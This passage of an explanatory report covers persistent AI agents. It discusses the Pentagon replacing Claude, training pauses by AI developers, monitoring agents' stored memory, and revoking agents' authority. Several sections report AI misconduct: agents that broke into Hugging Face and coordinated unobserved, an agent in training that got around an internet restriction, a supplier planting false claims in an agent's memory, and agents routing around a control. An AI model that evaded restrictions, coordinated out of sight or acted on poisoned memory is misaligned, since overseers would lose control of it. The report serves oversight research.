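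The deadline slipped, and the BBC could not establish why. Davies may have granted exemptions that ran past September, or the staff who hoped for a settlement may have held things up. The seven months therefore reflect reluctance as well as technical difficulty, and nobody outside the department can tell how much of each.

The end date is also in some doubt. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that they had seen Claude in wide use until the week before the October statement, including in operations against Iran, and several described it as embedded in Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC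 told*, reprinted by MyJoyOnline).

Both accounts could be partly true. Palantir might have moved Maven's main functions off Claude by the summer while some analysts still used it another way, and the BBC's sources didn't all say when they had last seen Claude inside Maven. But the sources included former officials and contractors who had worked closely with the department, and Michael had publicly predicted an easy exit. The conflict is a good reason not to treat his "months ago" as established.

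Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in November CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered that it was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. This answer is narrower than the October statement and leaves room for other uses, perhaps in cybersecurity, where officials had shown interest in Anthropic's Mythos model.

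It is also unclear whether the work is now better or worse. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much more than Claude and found Grok faster than both. In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. That difference mostly reflects the limits of GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, where staff couldn't build agents or connect a model to their inbox. Replacing Claude with another model on the same platform would not have changed those limits.

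The department depended on Claude in February by the definition used here, since it could not have stopped using it overnight without consequences it was unwilling to accept. Both sides acted on that belief. The government gave itself six months, and Amodei said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools in the middle of major combat operations. The department could manage the exit because it had half a year to prepare and several rivals were eager for the contract. The exit would probably have been far more disruptive if Claude had stopped working on the first day of the war.

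Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, even apart from the dispute. The department now uses several, which protects it better against a supplier that fails or falls behind than against suppliers that set their own conditions. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If another disagreement arises over such limits, the department could at least move its work to another supplier.

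### More like a chatbot than an agent

The Pentagon mostly did not use Claude as a persistent agent. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the deployment was more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. Claude ran on top of existing software, was available only in certain tightly controlled places, and could not launch a weapon or directly affect the world in any other way.

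A source close to Palantir told the magazine that swapping one model for another is simple. Kahn expected the work around the model to be slow, because staff have to disconnect each link to other software separately and the replacement needs security approval before it can be used on a classified network. In her experience, even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

People also have to unlearn habits. Someone who has used Claude for a year knows which kinds of answer need a second look. A new model makes different mistakes, and Kahn worried that in the early months staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes and miss the new ones. She expected the heaviest users to be most at risk because they had built the most customised workflows. The Pentagon's count of systems moved would not reflect this difficulty.

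A few of the deployed systems were closer to persistent agents. Programmers told Reuters they would lose agents they had created to search huge amounts of data. The agents may have had stored instructions, and perhaps some memory, but nothing in the reporting suggests that they acted under a standing mandate or made promises to anyone outside the department.

The case therefore leaves out much of what would make the supplier agent hard to remove. The intelligence reports stayed in the department's own databases after an analyst closed a session with Claude, and Claude was not corresponding with any foreign government. A company that removed the supplier agent would have the Pentagon's problems with connections and habits on a much smaller scale, but it would also have to recover the reasons for supplier B's rating and find out what the agent had promised supplier D.

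So the seven months are not a forecast for persistent agents. A small company has no classified networks and could approve a replacement in an afternoon. But Kahn's remark in October that these systems "are not just plug and play" was about a model that kept few records of its own, and it would apply more strongly to one that kept many.

### When developers stop their own work

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026 for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. The following month, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it held off until 28 August on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by being rewarded for successful attempts. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training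 exercises for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI stopped again in September after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

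These pauses are evidence that a developer can stop a training run when its managers decide to, even while rivals carry on. The delay is expensive, but mainly for the developer. No court or hospital was using the unfinished models, and customers waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra could keep using the model they had.

OpenAI briefly reversed its withdrawal of GPT-4o after complaints from users, most of whom had a newer model available in the same chat window. Withdrawing a model that thousands of organisations rely on would be much harder. If a developer found a serious fault in a model behind a million persistent agents, it would have to weigh the danger of leaving them running against the disruption of a sudden stop, which would leave suppliers unanswered and invoices unpaid. The case for delay would look stronger if its customers depended more on those agents.

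Lawmakers have started to ask for technical ways to stop AI systems. In October OpenAI told California's governor that it supported a requirement for "effective shutdown controls". The next month, a paper by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called technical kill switches redundant. Neither of the companies that paused training in the summer seems to have needed a new device to do so, which gives her view some support. For a model in wide use, building a switch would be easier than making sure customers could manage without the model for the following week.

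## What does persistence do to monitoring?

Nobody can stop a faulty agent until someone notices the fault. Checking one session at a time is enough for a chatbot that resets, but not for an agent that keeps state. Ding and colleagues point out that a record from an earlier session can shape or even authorise a later action.

Suppose the purchasing manager tells her agent in March to accept late safety certificates from supplier D while D moves to a new factory. Anyone who checked that session would approve it. D finishes the move in May, but nobody removes the instruction. In November the agent orders parts from D even though D's certificate expired in June. A checker who read only the November session would see an agent correctly following its manager's instruction.

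### How stored entries go wrong

The instruction about D was out of date. The manager could add a note that normal rules apply again, but the agent might not obey it. Ding and colleagues cite research in which agents violated users' earlier corrections most of the time, even after retrieving them. Many agents also keep their memory as plain text, with no way to mark a statement as true last spring but not now. An old summary can then override newer evidence because the agent's search ranks it higher.

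An agent can also draw too broad a lesson from a single success or failure and keep applying it. Suppose supplier C ignored two reminders but replied within an hour when the agent copied in C's chief executive. The agent stores this as its method for late suppliers. Next quarter it copies in the chief executive of supplier F, even though F's sales manager is on sick leave and has already promised the document.

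Some wrong entries come from outsiders. Supplier E might add a sentence to a delivery note claiming that head office has already approved its certificates. If the agent records this as fact, it may skip the check at E's next review, and screening that day's emails won't help because the claim is already in its notes. Once the agent has condensed those notes, the claim may read like company policy, with no sign that it came from E. People may also know little about what their agents have stored. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 entries from real systems, 96% of which the systems had created without the user's authorisation.

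Entries can also spread between agents. If the planning department's agent copies the claim about E into its own notes, the copy will remain after the manager corrects the original. In research that Ding and colleagues cite, harmful content spread more readily between agents that shared a memory than between agents with separate ones. Checking each agent separately may not reveal the problem, because the planning agent only relied on a source it was supposed to trust. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had worked together in the July break-in at Hugging Face. This is evidence that groups of agents can coordinate unobserved.

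### Fifty actions out of two thousand

Suppose the company extends the agent to all of its purchasing, where it takes 2,000 actions a day. At three minutes each, reading every action would keep twelve or thirteen people busy full time. The company instead has one reviewer, who reads 50 actions a day, chosen at random. The average time before she reads a faulty one is:

days = 1 ÷ (share of actions that are faulty × actions read per day)

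| | One-off errors | Wrong stored rule in daily use | Wrong stored rule used 12 times a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that are faulty | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Faulty actions per day | 0.4 | 20 | 0.13 |
| Average time until she reads one | 100 days | 2 days | 300 days |
| Faulty actions by then | 40 | 40 | 40 |

An agent might mistype a quantity once but apply a rule about copying in chief executives every day. The person monitoring it would come across the rule fifty times sooner because it produces so many more examples.

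The bottom row is the same in every column because the reviewer reads one action in forty, whatever the fault. She therefore sees a repeated fault sooner, but the agent has annoyed just as many suppliers by then. A repeated fault is also easier to repair, since deleting one rule stops all the later errors, whereas each mistyped quantity is a separate mistake. Slowing the agent down would limit the damage. The consultancy EY's *How should boards respond when their AI has a ‘heartbeat’* (2026) advises companies to control how fast agents can make changes and how many they can make at once. If the agent took only 1,000 actions a day and the reviewer still read 50, it would take about 20 faulty actions before she read one of them.

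These averages assume that she recognises a fault when she reads it. If she had only a one-in-five chance of recognising it, and each reading were independent, she would take ten days on average to catch the daily rule instead of two. But if she believes on Monday that copying in chief executives is company policy, she will probably still believe it on Tuesday. After thirty days she will have read about 15 of these emails, and they will look normal. She comes across a wrong rule sooner when the agent applies it often, but she also gets used to it. That makes it harder for her to recognise that the rule is wrong, especially if she no longer does enough purchasing herself to judge it.

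*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a small office shop that Anthropic had Claude run for a month. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes for less than they had cost, and the shop lost money. The receipt for one cube would have looked like any other sale, so someone had to compare it with the purchase price to spot the error.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information a person needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself. The reviewer should therefore read new entries in the agent's memory as well as a sample of its actions. An agent that sends hundreds of emails a day may add only a handful of standing rules a week, and she could read all of them. She would then see a rule that the agent won't use until next quarter, which she would probably miss for most of a year if she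 only sampled actions. This works only if the software stores rules separately from ordinary notes, so that she doesn't have to look for them among thousands of delivery dates.

### A company that doubled its output

A company also needs to keep someone free to do the reading. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The chief measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The study covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

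Output per engineer had nearly doubled by the tenth month. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

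The company's code didn't obviously get worse. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need quick fixes. Reviewers were also still reading the AI's work, since pull requests the company labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones.

He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. Their check for quick fixes covered only the two weeks after a change, which is too short to catch anything like the instruction about supplier D. The study also looked at coding tools, at a single company with an unusually generous AI budget. It shows how review can fall behind when AI speeds up the work, but doesn't measure the monitoring of persistent agents.

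Human review is thinning outside this company too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research that found many AI-generated pull requests receive no review. Having another AI system do the review may not solve this. A survey of developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that using AI for review removes the difficulty of keeping up with the volume. An AI reviewer that reads the same shared notes as the purchasing agent could also accept the same false claim about supplier E.

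### How closely people read requests

Many agents ask for permission before a risky action, so a person sees every such action instead of one in forty. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming tool approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the requests with its own automated check, and the testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. People may take more care with their own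 files, but these limitations don't explain the drop within a session as easily.

Programmers' own accounts are more flattering but still not reassuring. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who use AI agents, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Nearly two-thirds said they looked harder at unexpected requests. That is sensible, but it offers little protection against a wrong rule that has been in use for weeks, because by then people expect what it produces.

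Even a careful reader could not properly judge some approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that human review had contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request gave too little information, for example by showing a command without its effect on the files.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited budget, so that someone who gets five requests reads each one, while someone on the three-hundredth just clicks "approve". In this model, asking less often should help, but an experiment with people suggests that cutting the number of requests isn't enough.

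In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help plan a trip. One group had to decide on every action and approved 40.3% of the out-of-task ones. Another group first wrote rules for which kinds of action the assistant could take freely, had to ask about, or could never take. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then received about 11 requests each instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about.

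Part of that gap arises because people who had chosen "never" received no request, so some of the most cautious decisions were not counted. But even counting the actions their rules blocked outright, the share of the seven actions that the second group stopped was about 20 percentage points lower. Yan's simulation was short and had nothing real at stake, and some later recruits were added to the second group without random assignment. Still, the result suggests that a standing mandate full of "ask me first" clauses may not keep an agent in check.

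What an agent asks people to approve may matter more than how often it asks. Anthropic's users rejected 3% of requests about single actions but 39% of the plans that Claude proposed. A plan gives people something to disagree with, and they may also have more opinions about plans. The purchasing agent could likewise ask the manager before it stores the rule about chief executives, instead of asking her about each email.

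Users can supervise an agent more closely even while approving fewer of its steps. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes research in which experienced users let the agent run for longer without approving each step, but interrupted it more often. They could interrupt it because they were at their desks while it worked. A persistent agent that starts on a schedule at 8 a.m. often has nobody watching who could interrupt it.

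### What a record must contain

When live review misses an error, the company has to work out later what happened. Suppose a part from supplier D fails in January, and an auditor asks why the agent placed the November order. The auditor would need four things.

| What the record must contain | In supplier D's case | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The action | The order as the agent sent it, with the time and recipient | Nobody can tell whether it matched what the manager had approved |
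| The state it relied on | The March instruction about D, its source, and the version the agent read | The order looks like a one-off error, so nobody searches for others |
| The mandate in force | The manager's instructions as they stood that day, and any approval she gave | A change she made in December makes a permitted order look forbidden |
| The identity used | The agent's account, and the person it was acting for | If the agent used the manager's login, the order appears to be hers |

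The company has to record the action itself because an approval doesn't prove what the system did. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the system carries out.

Asking the agent in January why it placed the order is a poor substitute for the record of its state. It would answer from its current notes, which have changed over two months. If it has since condensed the instruction about D into "certificates handled", it might give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with why it placed the order.

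Ordinary software logs, including Autopilot's, usually record the action and the account. An auditor also needs the stored entries and the mandate, which are harder to obtain. Ding and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of several widely used assistants and found that users can often view or delete stored memories. The controls rarely show which earlier records went into a summary or what permissions applied when the system wrote it. A user can therefore see that the assistant has stored a claim about supplier E but can't find out why.

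### Privacy and cost

Storage need not cost much. If the agent's notes take up one megabyte and the company saves a full copy with each of 2,000 daily actions, it will accumulate about 730 gigabytes in a year. It could avoid most of that by storing each version of an entry once and recording which versions each action used. Some designs also keep the original evidence for every fact and check it before the agent may rely on that fact. Ding and colleagues note that this adds storage and delay, and that no benchmark yet measures how much.

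Privacy is the harder problem. Suppose supplier D's contact said a certificate was late because her husband was ill. The company has good reason to record that it gave D more time, but little reason to keep a record of his illness for years. If she asks the company to delete that detail, it may also have to remove it from summaries, search indexes and the planning agent's notes.

A log that nobody can alter is strong evidence for an auditor, but Ding and colleagues point out that honouring a deletion request would break the rule against altering it. The company could put the personal explanation in a separate file and have the log refer to it. If the file were deleted, the company would still know who had granted the extension and when. The auditor could no longer check whether the reason was good, which may be acceptable for a two-week extension but not for a decision that made a supplier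 lose its contract.

Deleting all logs after a fixed time protects privacy, but it can remove the source of an instruction that a persistent agent still follows. With a 90-day limit, the company would have lost the March conversation about supplier D by the end of June, though the instruction from it was still influencing orders in November. It would be safer to keep the source of an entry for as long as the agent can act on that entry. If the company has to delete the source sooner, the manager should decide whether to reconfirm the instruction or remove it.

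## What does it take to revoke a persistent agent?

Suppose a part from supplier D fails in January, and the company traces the order to the agent's outdated instruction about D's certificates. The company has already hired a buyer and decides to take all purchasing away from the agent. An administrator could stop the agent's program in seconds, but the scheduler would restart it for the next job.

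To revoke an agent, the company has to withdraw the agent's authority and make sure that every system and party that relied on that authority stops accepting it. Much of that authority exists outside the running program. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list queued messages, timers, reservations and credentials among the ways it can persist after the program stops. The Pentagon's removal of Claude mostly avoided this problem because Claude worked more like a chatbot there and made no promises to outsiders.

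### One Friday afternoon

At 3 p.m. on a Friday, the agent is partway through an order for 400 brackets from supplier B. It has asked a freight agent, which books lorries for several departments, to reserve one for Tuesday. It has also promised supplier D an answer on Monday about a late delivery.

The administrator has to prepare before stopping the agent. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which discusses shutting down agents under test, points out that a program may be set to start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The company's warehouse system might reorder every standard part if the agent fails to check in for a day, so the administrator has to switch that rule off first. If a service must continue, a trusted replacement also has to take over before the agent stops, so the buyer needs her own logins and a budget by Friday lunchtime.

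The administrator then stops the agent's running work, including anything it has handed to other programs. If she skips this step, the order for brackets goes ahead. Clicking "cancel" may not stop the order. Zhu and Wang explain that in MCP and A2A, two protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another, cancellation is a request and doesn't guarantee that the work has stopped.

The next step is to remove the agent's schedules and triggers. The agent starts at 8 a.m. on weekdays and whenever a supplier sends an email. If those jobs stay on the scheduler's list, the halted agent will start again at the next scheduled time or supplier email.

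The purchasing agent's credentials can be hard to withdraw completely. Its main account is easy to close, but supplier A's portal may have issued it a separate key, and the freight agent may hold a permission that came from the purchasing agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's active session from permanently removing its identity and entitlements. If the company only ends the session, other systems may still accept the agent's credentials, and anyone with the key to A's portal could order parts in the company's name. The company's own account with A should stay open because the buyer needs it. *Delegation Rights* (2026) holds that a user should be able to end an agent's authority without closing the account it worked through, which is difficult if the agent has been using the manager's password.

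The company should then isolate the agent's stored state, so that people can read it but no agent can act on it. It also has to find any copies, such as the planning agent's note that head office has approved supplier E's certificates. Otherwise the false claim will keep influencing orders through the planning agent. The company should not delete everything at once, because it would lose its only explanation of supplier B's rating. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of research, recommends quarantine before deletion, along with a record of which items came from which, because a hasty repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

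Suppliers, the freight firm and the bank need to know that the agent no longer buys for the company and who has replaced it. A supplier that hasn't been told may accept a stray order or send an urgent question to a mailbox that nobody reads.

The buyer then goes through the unfinished commitments one at a time. She finds out whether B received the order for brackets, keeps or cancels the lorry, and answers D on Monday. Without this step, the company could break a promise nobody there knew about, or pay for a lorry with nothing to carry.

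Finally, somebody has to take over the agent's standing duty, which included work that nobody requests, such as noticing that a certificate will expire next month. If the company hands over only the open orders, those will go smoothly, but the certificates will lapse, perhaps unnoticed until another part fails.

### Checking that nothing is still running

Zhu and Wang describe a case in which all the usual signs of a successful stop are misleading. At the company, this would mean that the administrator receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the purchasing agent's credentials and sees that its program has ended. But the freight agent already has the request in its queue, so it can still turn Tuesday's reservation into a paid booking.

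Shutting down the freight agent would prevent the booking, but would also strand the sales department's deliveries. *VERA* (2026) offers a rule for such cases. Let G be a map of who has delegated authority to whom, and let e be the delegation that the company withdraws. The agents that should lose their authority are:

reach(G) − reach(G without e)

Here "reach" means all the agents that a chain of delegations connects to an original source of authority. The freight agent keeps its authority because the sales department still delegates to it, while a customs-form agent that only purchasing used would lose its authority. The rule assumes that one valid chain is enough for an agent to keep its authority. *VERA* acknowledges that other policies need a different formula. A company that requires two departments to approve every booking would need one.

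The freight agent might still use its authority from sales to finish the purchasing job. Zhu and Wang's method is meant to prevent this. The company first records that the purchasing agent's authority has ended, so that no system issues new permissions under it. Every system that can commit the company to something, such as the freight firm's booking page, then starts refusing requests under the old authority and reports what it accepted before then. The company also accounts for any messages still in transit. The freight agent may continue a job only if it explicitly switches to another authority that covers the job by itself.

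The method gives one of three answers: the old authority can have no further effect, it still can, or nobody can tell. If a system doesn't respond, the answer is "nobody can tell", however long the company waits. If supplier A's portal can neither refuse old requests nor report what it has accepted, the software can't determine whether the old authority still has effect, and the buyer will have to phone the supplier.

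Zhu and Wang ran 17 scripted cases, and all came out as they expected. In runs that only cancelled the work, or only recorded that the agent's authority had ended, an action the agent had scheduled earlier still took effect. In runs with checks at the receiving systems, the checks blocked it. No outside provider took part, so the tests support the logic of the method but don't show that freight firms would install the checks. The method also doesn't undo past actions or complete any unfinished business, so D would still be waiting for its answer.

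### When removing the cause leaves the effect

Sometimes a company wants to stop one thing its agents do without stopping the rest of their work. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, argue that a group of agents can keep an ability even after whatever gave them that ability is removed. In their imaginary logistics system, planning agents issue routes, checking agents verify them, dispatching agents send out vehicles, and repair agents keep communications working. At first every trip needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes to it.

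The checkers then start keeping verified routes for reuse, and the repair agents learn to restore failed links. Deliveries speed up, and no agent exceeds its role. When the supervisor next closes a region, she withholds routes as before, but a checker passes a stored route through a repaired link and the vehicles go anyway. She could not have predicted this from delivery times or compliance reports, which look normal until somebody tries to close a region.

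The ability to dispatch vehicles originally came from fresh routes, but stored routes and repaired links now sustain it. Han and Boyle therefore propose controlling the authority to dispatch, with a gate that accepts a vehicle request only if it carries a current authorisation for the region. The supervisor would test the gate before the old control stopped working. The checkers could keep their stored routes.

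Han and Boyle count an intervention as feasible if it meets two conditions:

Risk ≤ ε and Service ≥ u

Risk is the worst-case probability that the prohibited effect still occurs within a set period, allowing for ways the agents might adapt. Service is the useful work that continues. Somebody has to choose the maximum acceptable risk, ε, and the minimum acceptable service, u. Suppose the purchasing company wants to stop buying from supplier E. It accepts at most a 1% chance that an order still reaches E, and wants at least 95% of its other orders to go out on time. Removing E from the approved list might meet both limits at first. If the planning agent later saves reorder templates that bypass the list, the risk could rise well above 1% even though the list still works as before. Switching off every agent would meet the risk limit but not the service limit. Checking each order as it leaves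 the company could meet both.

Han and Boyle propose a research programme and report no experiments, so their paper provides no evidence of how often agents outgrow a control in this way. They concede that the gate is easy to add once somebody knows about the bypass, and that agents may find a way around the gate too. Still, the example is a good reason to withdraw permission at the point where money or goods move, since an agent may no longer need the information it started with.

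### What deletion leaves behind

Once the agent's state is safely isolated, the company has to correct or delete parts of it. Ding and colleagues' survey suggests that research offers limited help with this. They labelled each of the 435 works they surveyed by which stages of handling state it addressed, and a work could count towards several stages.

| Stage | Works out of 435 |
|---|---|
| Retrieving records | 269 |
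| Writing them | 200 |
| Updating | 127 |
| Auditing | 88 |
| Forgetting | 66 |
| Rollback | 27 |

Agreement on these labels was 0.82 in the survey's blind check of 236 works. Rollback is rare even though the survey's search deliberately targeted it. The 27 works also cover quite different operations, and restoring a stored fact is much easier than reversing a half-finished task or undoing a payment. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery from corrupted state succeeded or what resources it required.

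*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found a similar pattern in 63 public papers and other materials on agents. Recovery or rollback was clearly present in two and partly present in 38. Many mentioned rollback without specifying which effects it could undo. The paper warns that these counts don't measure how common rollback is, since developers may have controls they haven't published.

Deletion often fails because copies and summaries of the record remain. If the buyer deletes the March instruction about supplier D, the agent still has its summary of the instruction, the numerical version in the search index and any copy that the planning agent made. Correcting a record also doesn't change summaries that the agent wrote from the old version. Some systems "forget" by ranking old entries lower, so some searches can still find them. ChatGPT handles deletion separately for saved memories, past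 chats, files and connected apps, according to the public documentation that Ding and colleagues reviewed.

Ding and colleagues describe one method that withdraws everything derived from a deleted record and republishes only what passes a check. It works only if the system has tracked which records came from which. If the agent lost that information when it condensed its notes, someone has to search for the derived records by hand. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* says a rollback should also cover permissions, learned skills, stored plans, shared files and external outputs, though it notes that existing studies motivate this requirement but don't prove it.

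Deleting an agent completely still leaves earlier decisions in place. The accounts department may keep paying some suppliers early because of ratings the agent proposed a year ago. *AI Debris* (2026), named for such after-effects, proposes that organisations trace them when they retire a system, though its proposed indicators still need validation.

### A test of what memory systems record

Ding and colleagues also built a small test of whether memory systems keep the information that revocation requires. They gave seven systems sequences of events in nine patterns. In one, a user deleted information that also appeared in a summary. In another, an agent restarted after somebody had withdrawn its permission. The systems had 15 duties, such as recording a deletion, reporting the current permissions or refusing a task whose permission had lapsed. The test also included 41 checks for leaks, such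 as deleted information that reappeared.

| System | Duties performed (of 15) | Leak checks passed (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the test's rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Three systems that stored the full text | 7 each | 40 each |
| Imitation of Mem0, which extracts short facts | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0 itself | 3 | 36 |

The system without memory passed every leak check because it had nothing to leak, so a single combined score would have overstated its performance. The full-text systems could detect from the text that a user had deleted something, but they kept no record of which permissions were in force and failed the duties that depended on such a record. Mem0, a software package for agent memory, did worse because the short facts it stored left out even more. It also returned a billing address that the user had deleted. Ding and colleagues had four small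 language models read the full text, and none performed more than seven duties.

These results show that the systems failed in the set-ups that Ding and colleagues tested, not that products on sale generally fail. The test included one local installation of Mem0. Ding and colleagues wrote both the duties and the reference program that performed them all, so the program's perfect score shows only that a system can perform the duties. They didn't try adding a permission record and a deletion log to the weaker systems, which would have helped show whether those systems lacked only the right records. They also didn't measure how long recovery takes or what it costs.

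### A supplier who hasn't heard

Suppose the administrator revokes the agent at 3 p.m., but the order for brackets is already in a queue and reaches supplier B at 3:20. B starts cutting steel. The agent no longer has authority to buy, but B doesn't know that, and the company may still have to pay.

The law of agency distinguishes actual authority from apparent authority. Both rest on a reasonable belief traceable to the principal's words or conduct, according to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025). Actual authority depends on the agent's belief, and apparent authority on the third party's. A principal can end actual authority by telling the agent that it is over, under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential statement of American law excerpted in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*. But telling the agent does not change what a third party such as B believes.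 The company has paid for everything the agent ordered for two years, so B has good reason to think that another order is genuine.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, write that ending an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end its apparent authority, citing section 3.11 of the Restatement. They also cite *Drew v Nunn* (1879), an English case in which the principal's insanity ended his agent's actual authority, but the principal remained bound to a trader who had no notice of the change.

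Trans-Lex's *Agency by estoppel / apparent authority*, which states the principle for international trade, limits this protection to third parties who believe in the agent's authority reasonably and in good faith. If the order were for 40,000 brackets instead of the usual 400, B would probably have to check the agent's authority. A program also isn't a legal agent, so a court would have to decide how far the rule applies to one. The company could avoid the dispute by phoning B at 3.05.

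A company can phone a few dozen suppliers to say it has revoked its agent, but an agent that trades with thousands of other agents could place many orders before the company had told them all. Blycha and colleagues propose a system in which each company runs a program that checks an agent's authority before accepting anything from it. When a company revokes its agent, the system notifies its trading partners' checking programs, which refuse the agent's orders. The partners can agree by contract that a revocation counts as notice from the moment the system records it. The system also logs when the authority ended and when the agent stopped, so the company can measure the delay between the two.

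*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a related public register that would show each agent's limits. A supplier could check, for example, that an agent may commit its firm to at most $10,000, and only until a certain date.

Blycha and colleagues' proposal depends heavily on who joins. They accept that an entry in the register would count as notice to outsiders with no such contract only if legislation provided for it. Firms can also run agents outside the system. Even among members, a revocation takes time to reach every partner, and their contracts have to settle who bears the losses in between. The system's benefits are also untested so far, as Blycha and colleagues have yet to report results from a simulation that is comparing agents under the system with agents under existing controls. For now, the purchasing company would do better to keep an accurate list of whom to call.

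### The order that goes out twice

On Monday the buyer finds that the agent's notes list the brackets as "awaiting confirmation". If she orders them again and B did receive the first order, the company will get 800.

The same danger arises when service returns after an outage such as the one at Microsoft in November. The opinion piece in Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical hospital purchasing agent that orders supplies just before its connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never reaches the agent. A staff member phones and learns that the boxes are already on a truck. When the connection returns, the agent's notes still list the task as unfinished, and it could order a second shipment.

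Suppose the purchasing company has 30 unconfirmed orders after an outage, and suppliers received 24 of them. Resending all 30 would create 24 duplicates, while dropping all 30 would mean six orders never reach a supplier. Someone has to compare the agent's records with the suppliers', which would take five hours at one ten-minute call per order.

Order numbers can automate much of this if the agent sends the same number when it repeats a request and the supplier's system ignores repeated numbers. Ding and colleagues describe research in which agents that resumed from a saved copy worded their requests slightly differently the second time, so the receiving systems treated the requests as new. Restoring the copy could also revive a permission the agent had already used up. The safer design records each irreversible action and its result, and the agent reads the result from the record instead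 of sending the request again.

Eurasia Review would let the agent help compare the records but not authorise a new purchase just because an old task looks unfinished. Similarly, Han and Boyle think restarting requires more evidence than stopping. Under their proposal, someone with the right to impose a narrow stop could do so at once, and others would review it later. A restart would need fresh evidence and independent approval. The stop control also has to work during the outage. If one login service controls the agent, the override and the backup system, the company could lose all three together.

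### Agents whose owner has left

Revoking an agent starts with somebody who knows what it does. Suppose the purchasing manager had resigned in December and nobody had taken over the agent. If it used her login, it would stop when the company closed her account on her last day, and supplier D would hear nothing. If it had its own account, it would keep running, because its authority comes from the company, not from her. It might then follow her instruction about D's certificates for years.

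*Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends treating an agent as a non-human employee with a formal leaving process. The company removes the agent from every access list, then transfers or shuts down whatever it owns. The purchasing company could also require the manager to name a successor or end the agent's role before her last day. Each agent in Microsoft's Autopilot has a named person responsible for it, which helps administrators, but they still need to notice when that person has left.

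Blycha and colleagues propose that a detached agent lose its authority when its credentials expire or when it fails to check in for too long. That would protect trading partners who use their system, but it wouldn't transfer the agent's work to anyone.

Deciding whether to revoke an ownerless agent is hard because nobody can tell the administrator who relies on it. She could first withdraw its power to spend money or write to outsiders, but still let it read records and prepare drafts. The drafts would show her what the agent had been doing, and colleagues who missed its work would probably contact her. She could then find a new owner for each duty that still mattered before revoking the rest of the agent's authority.

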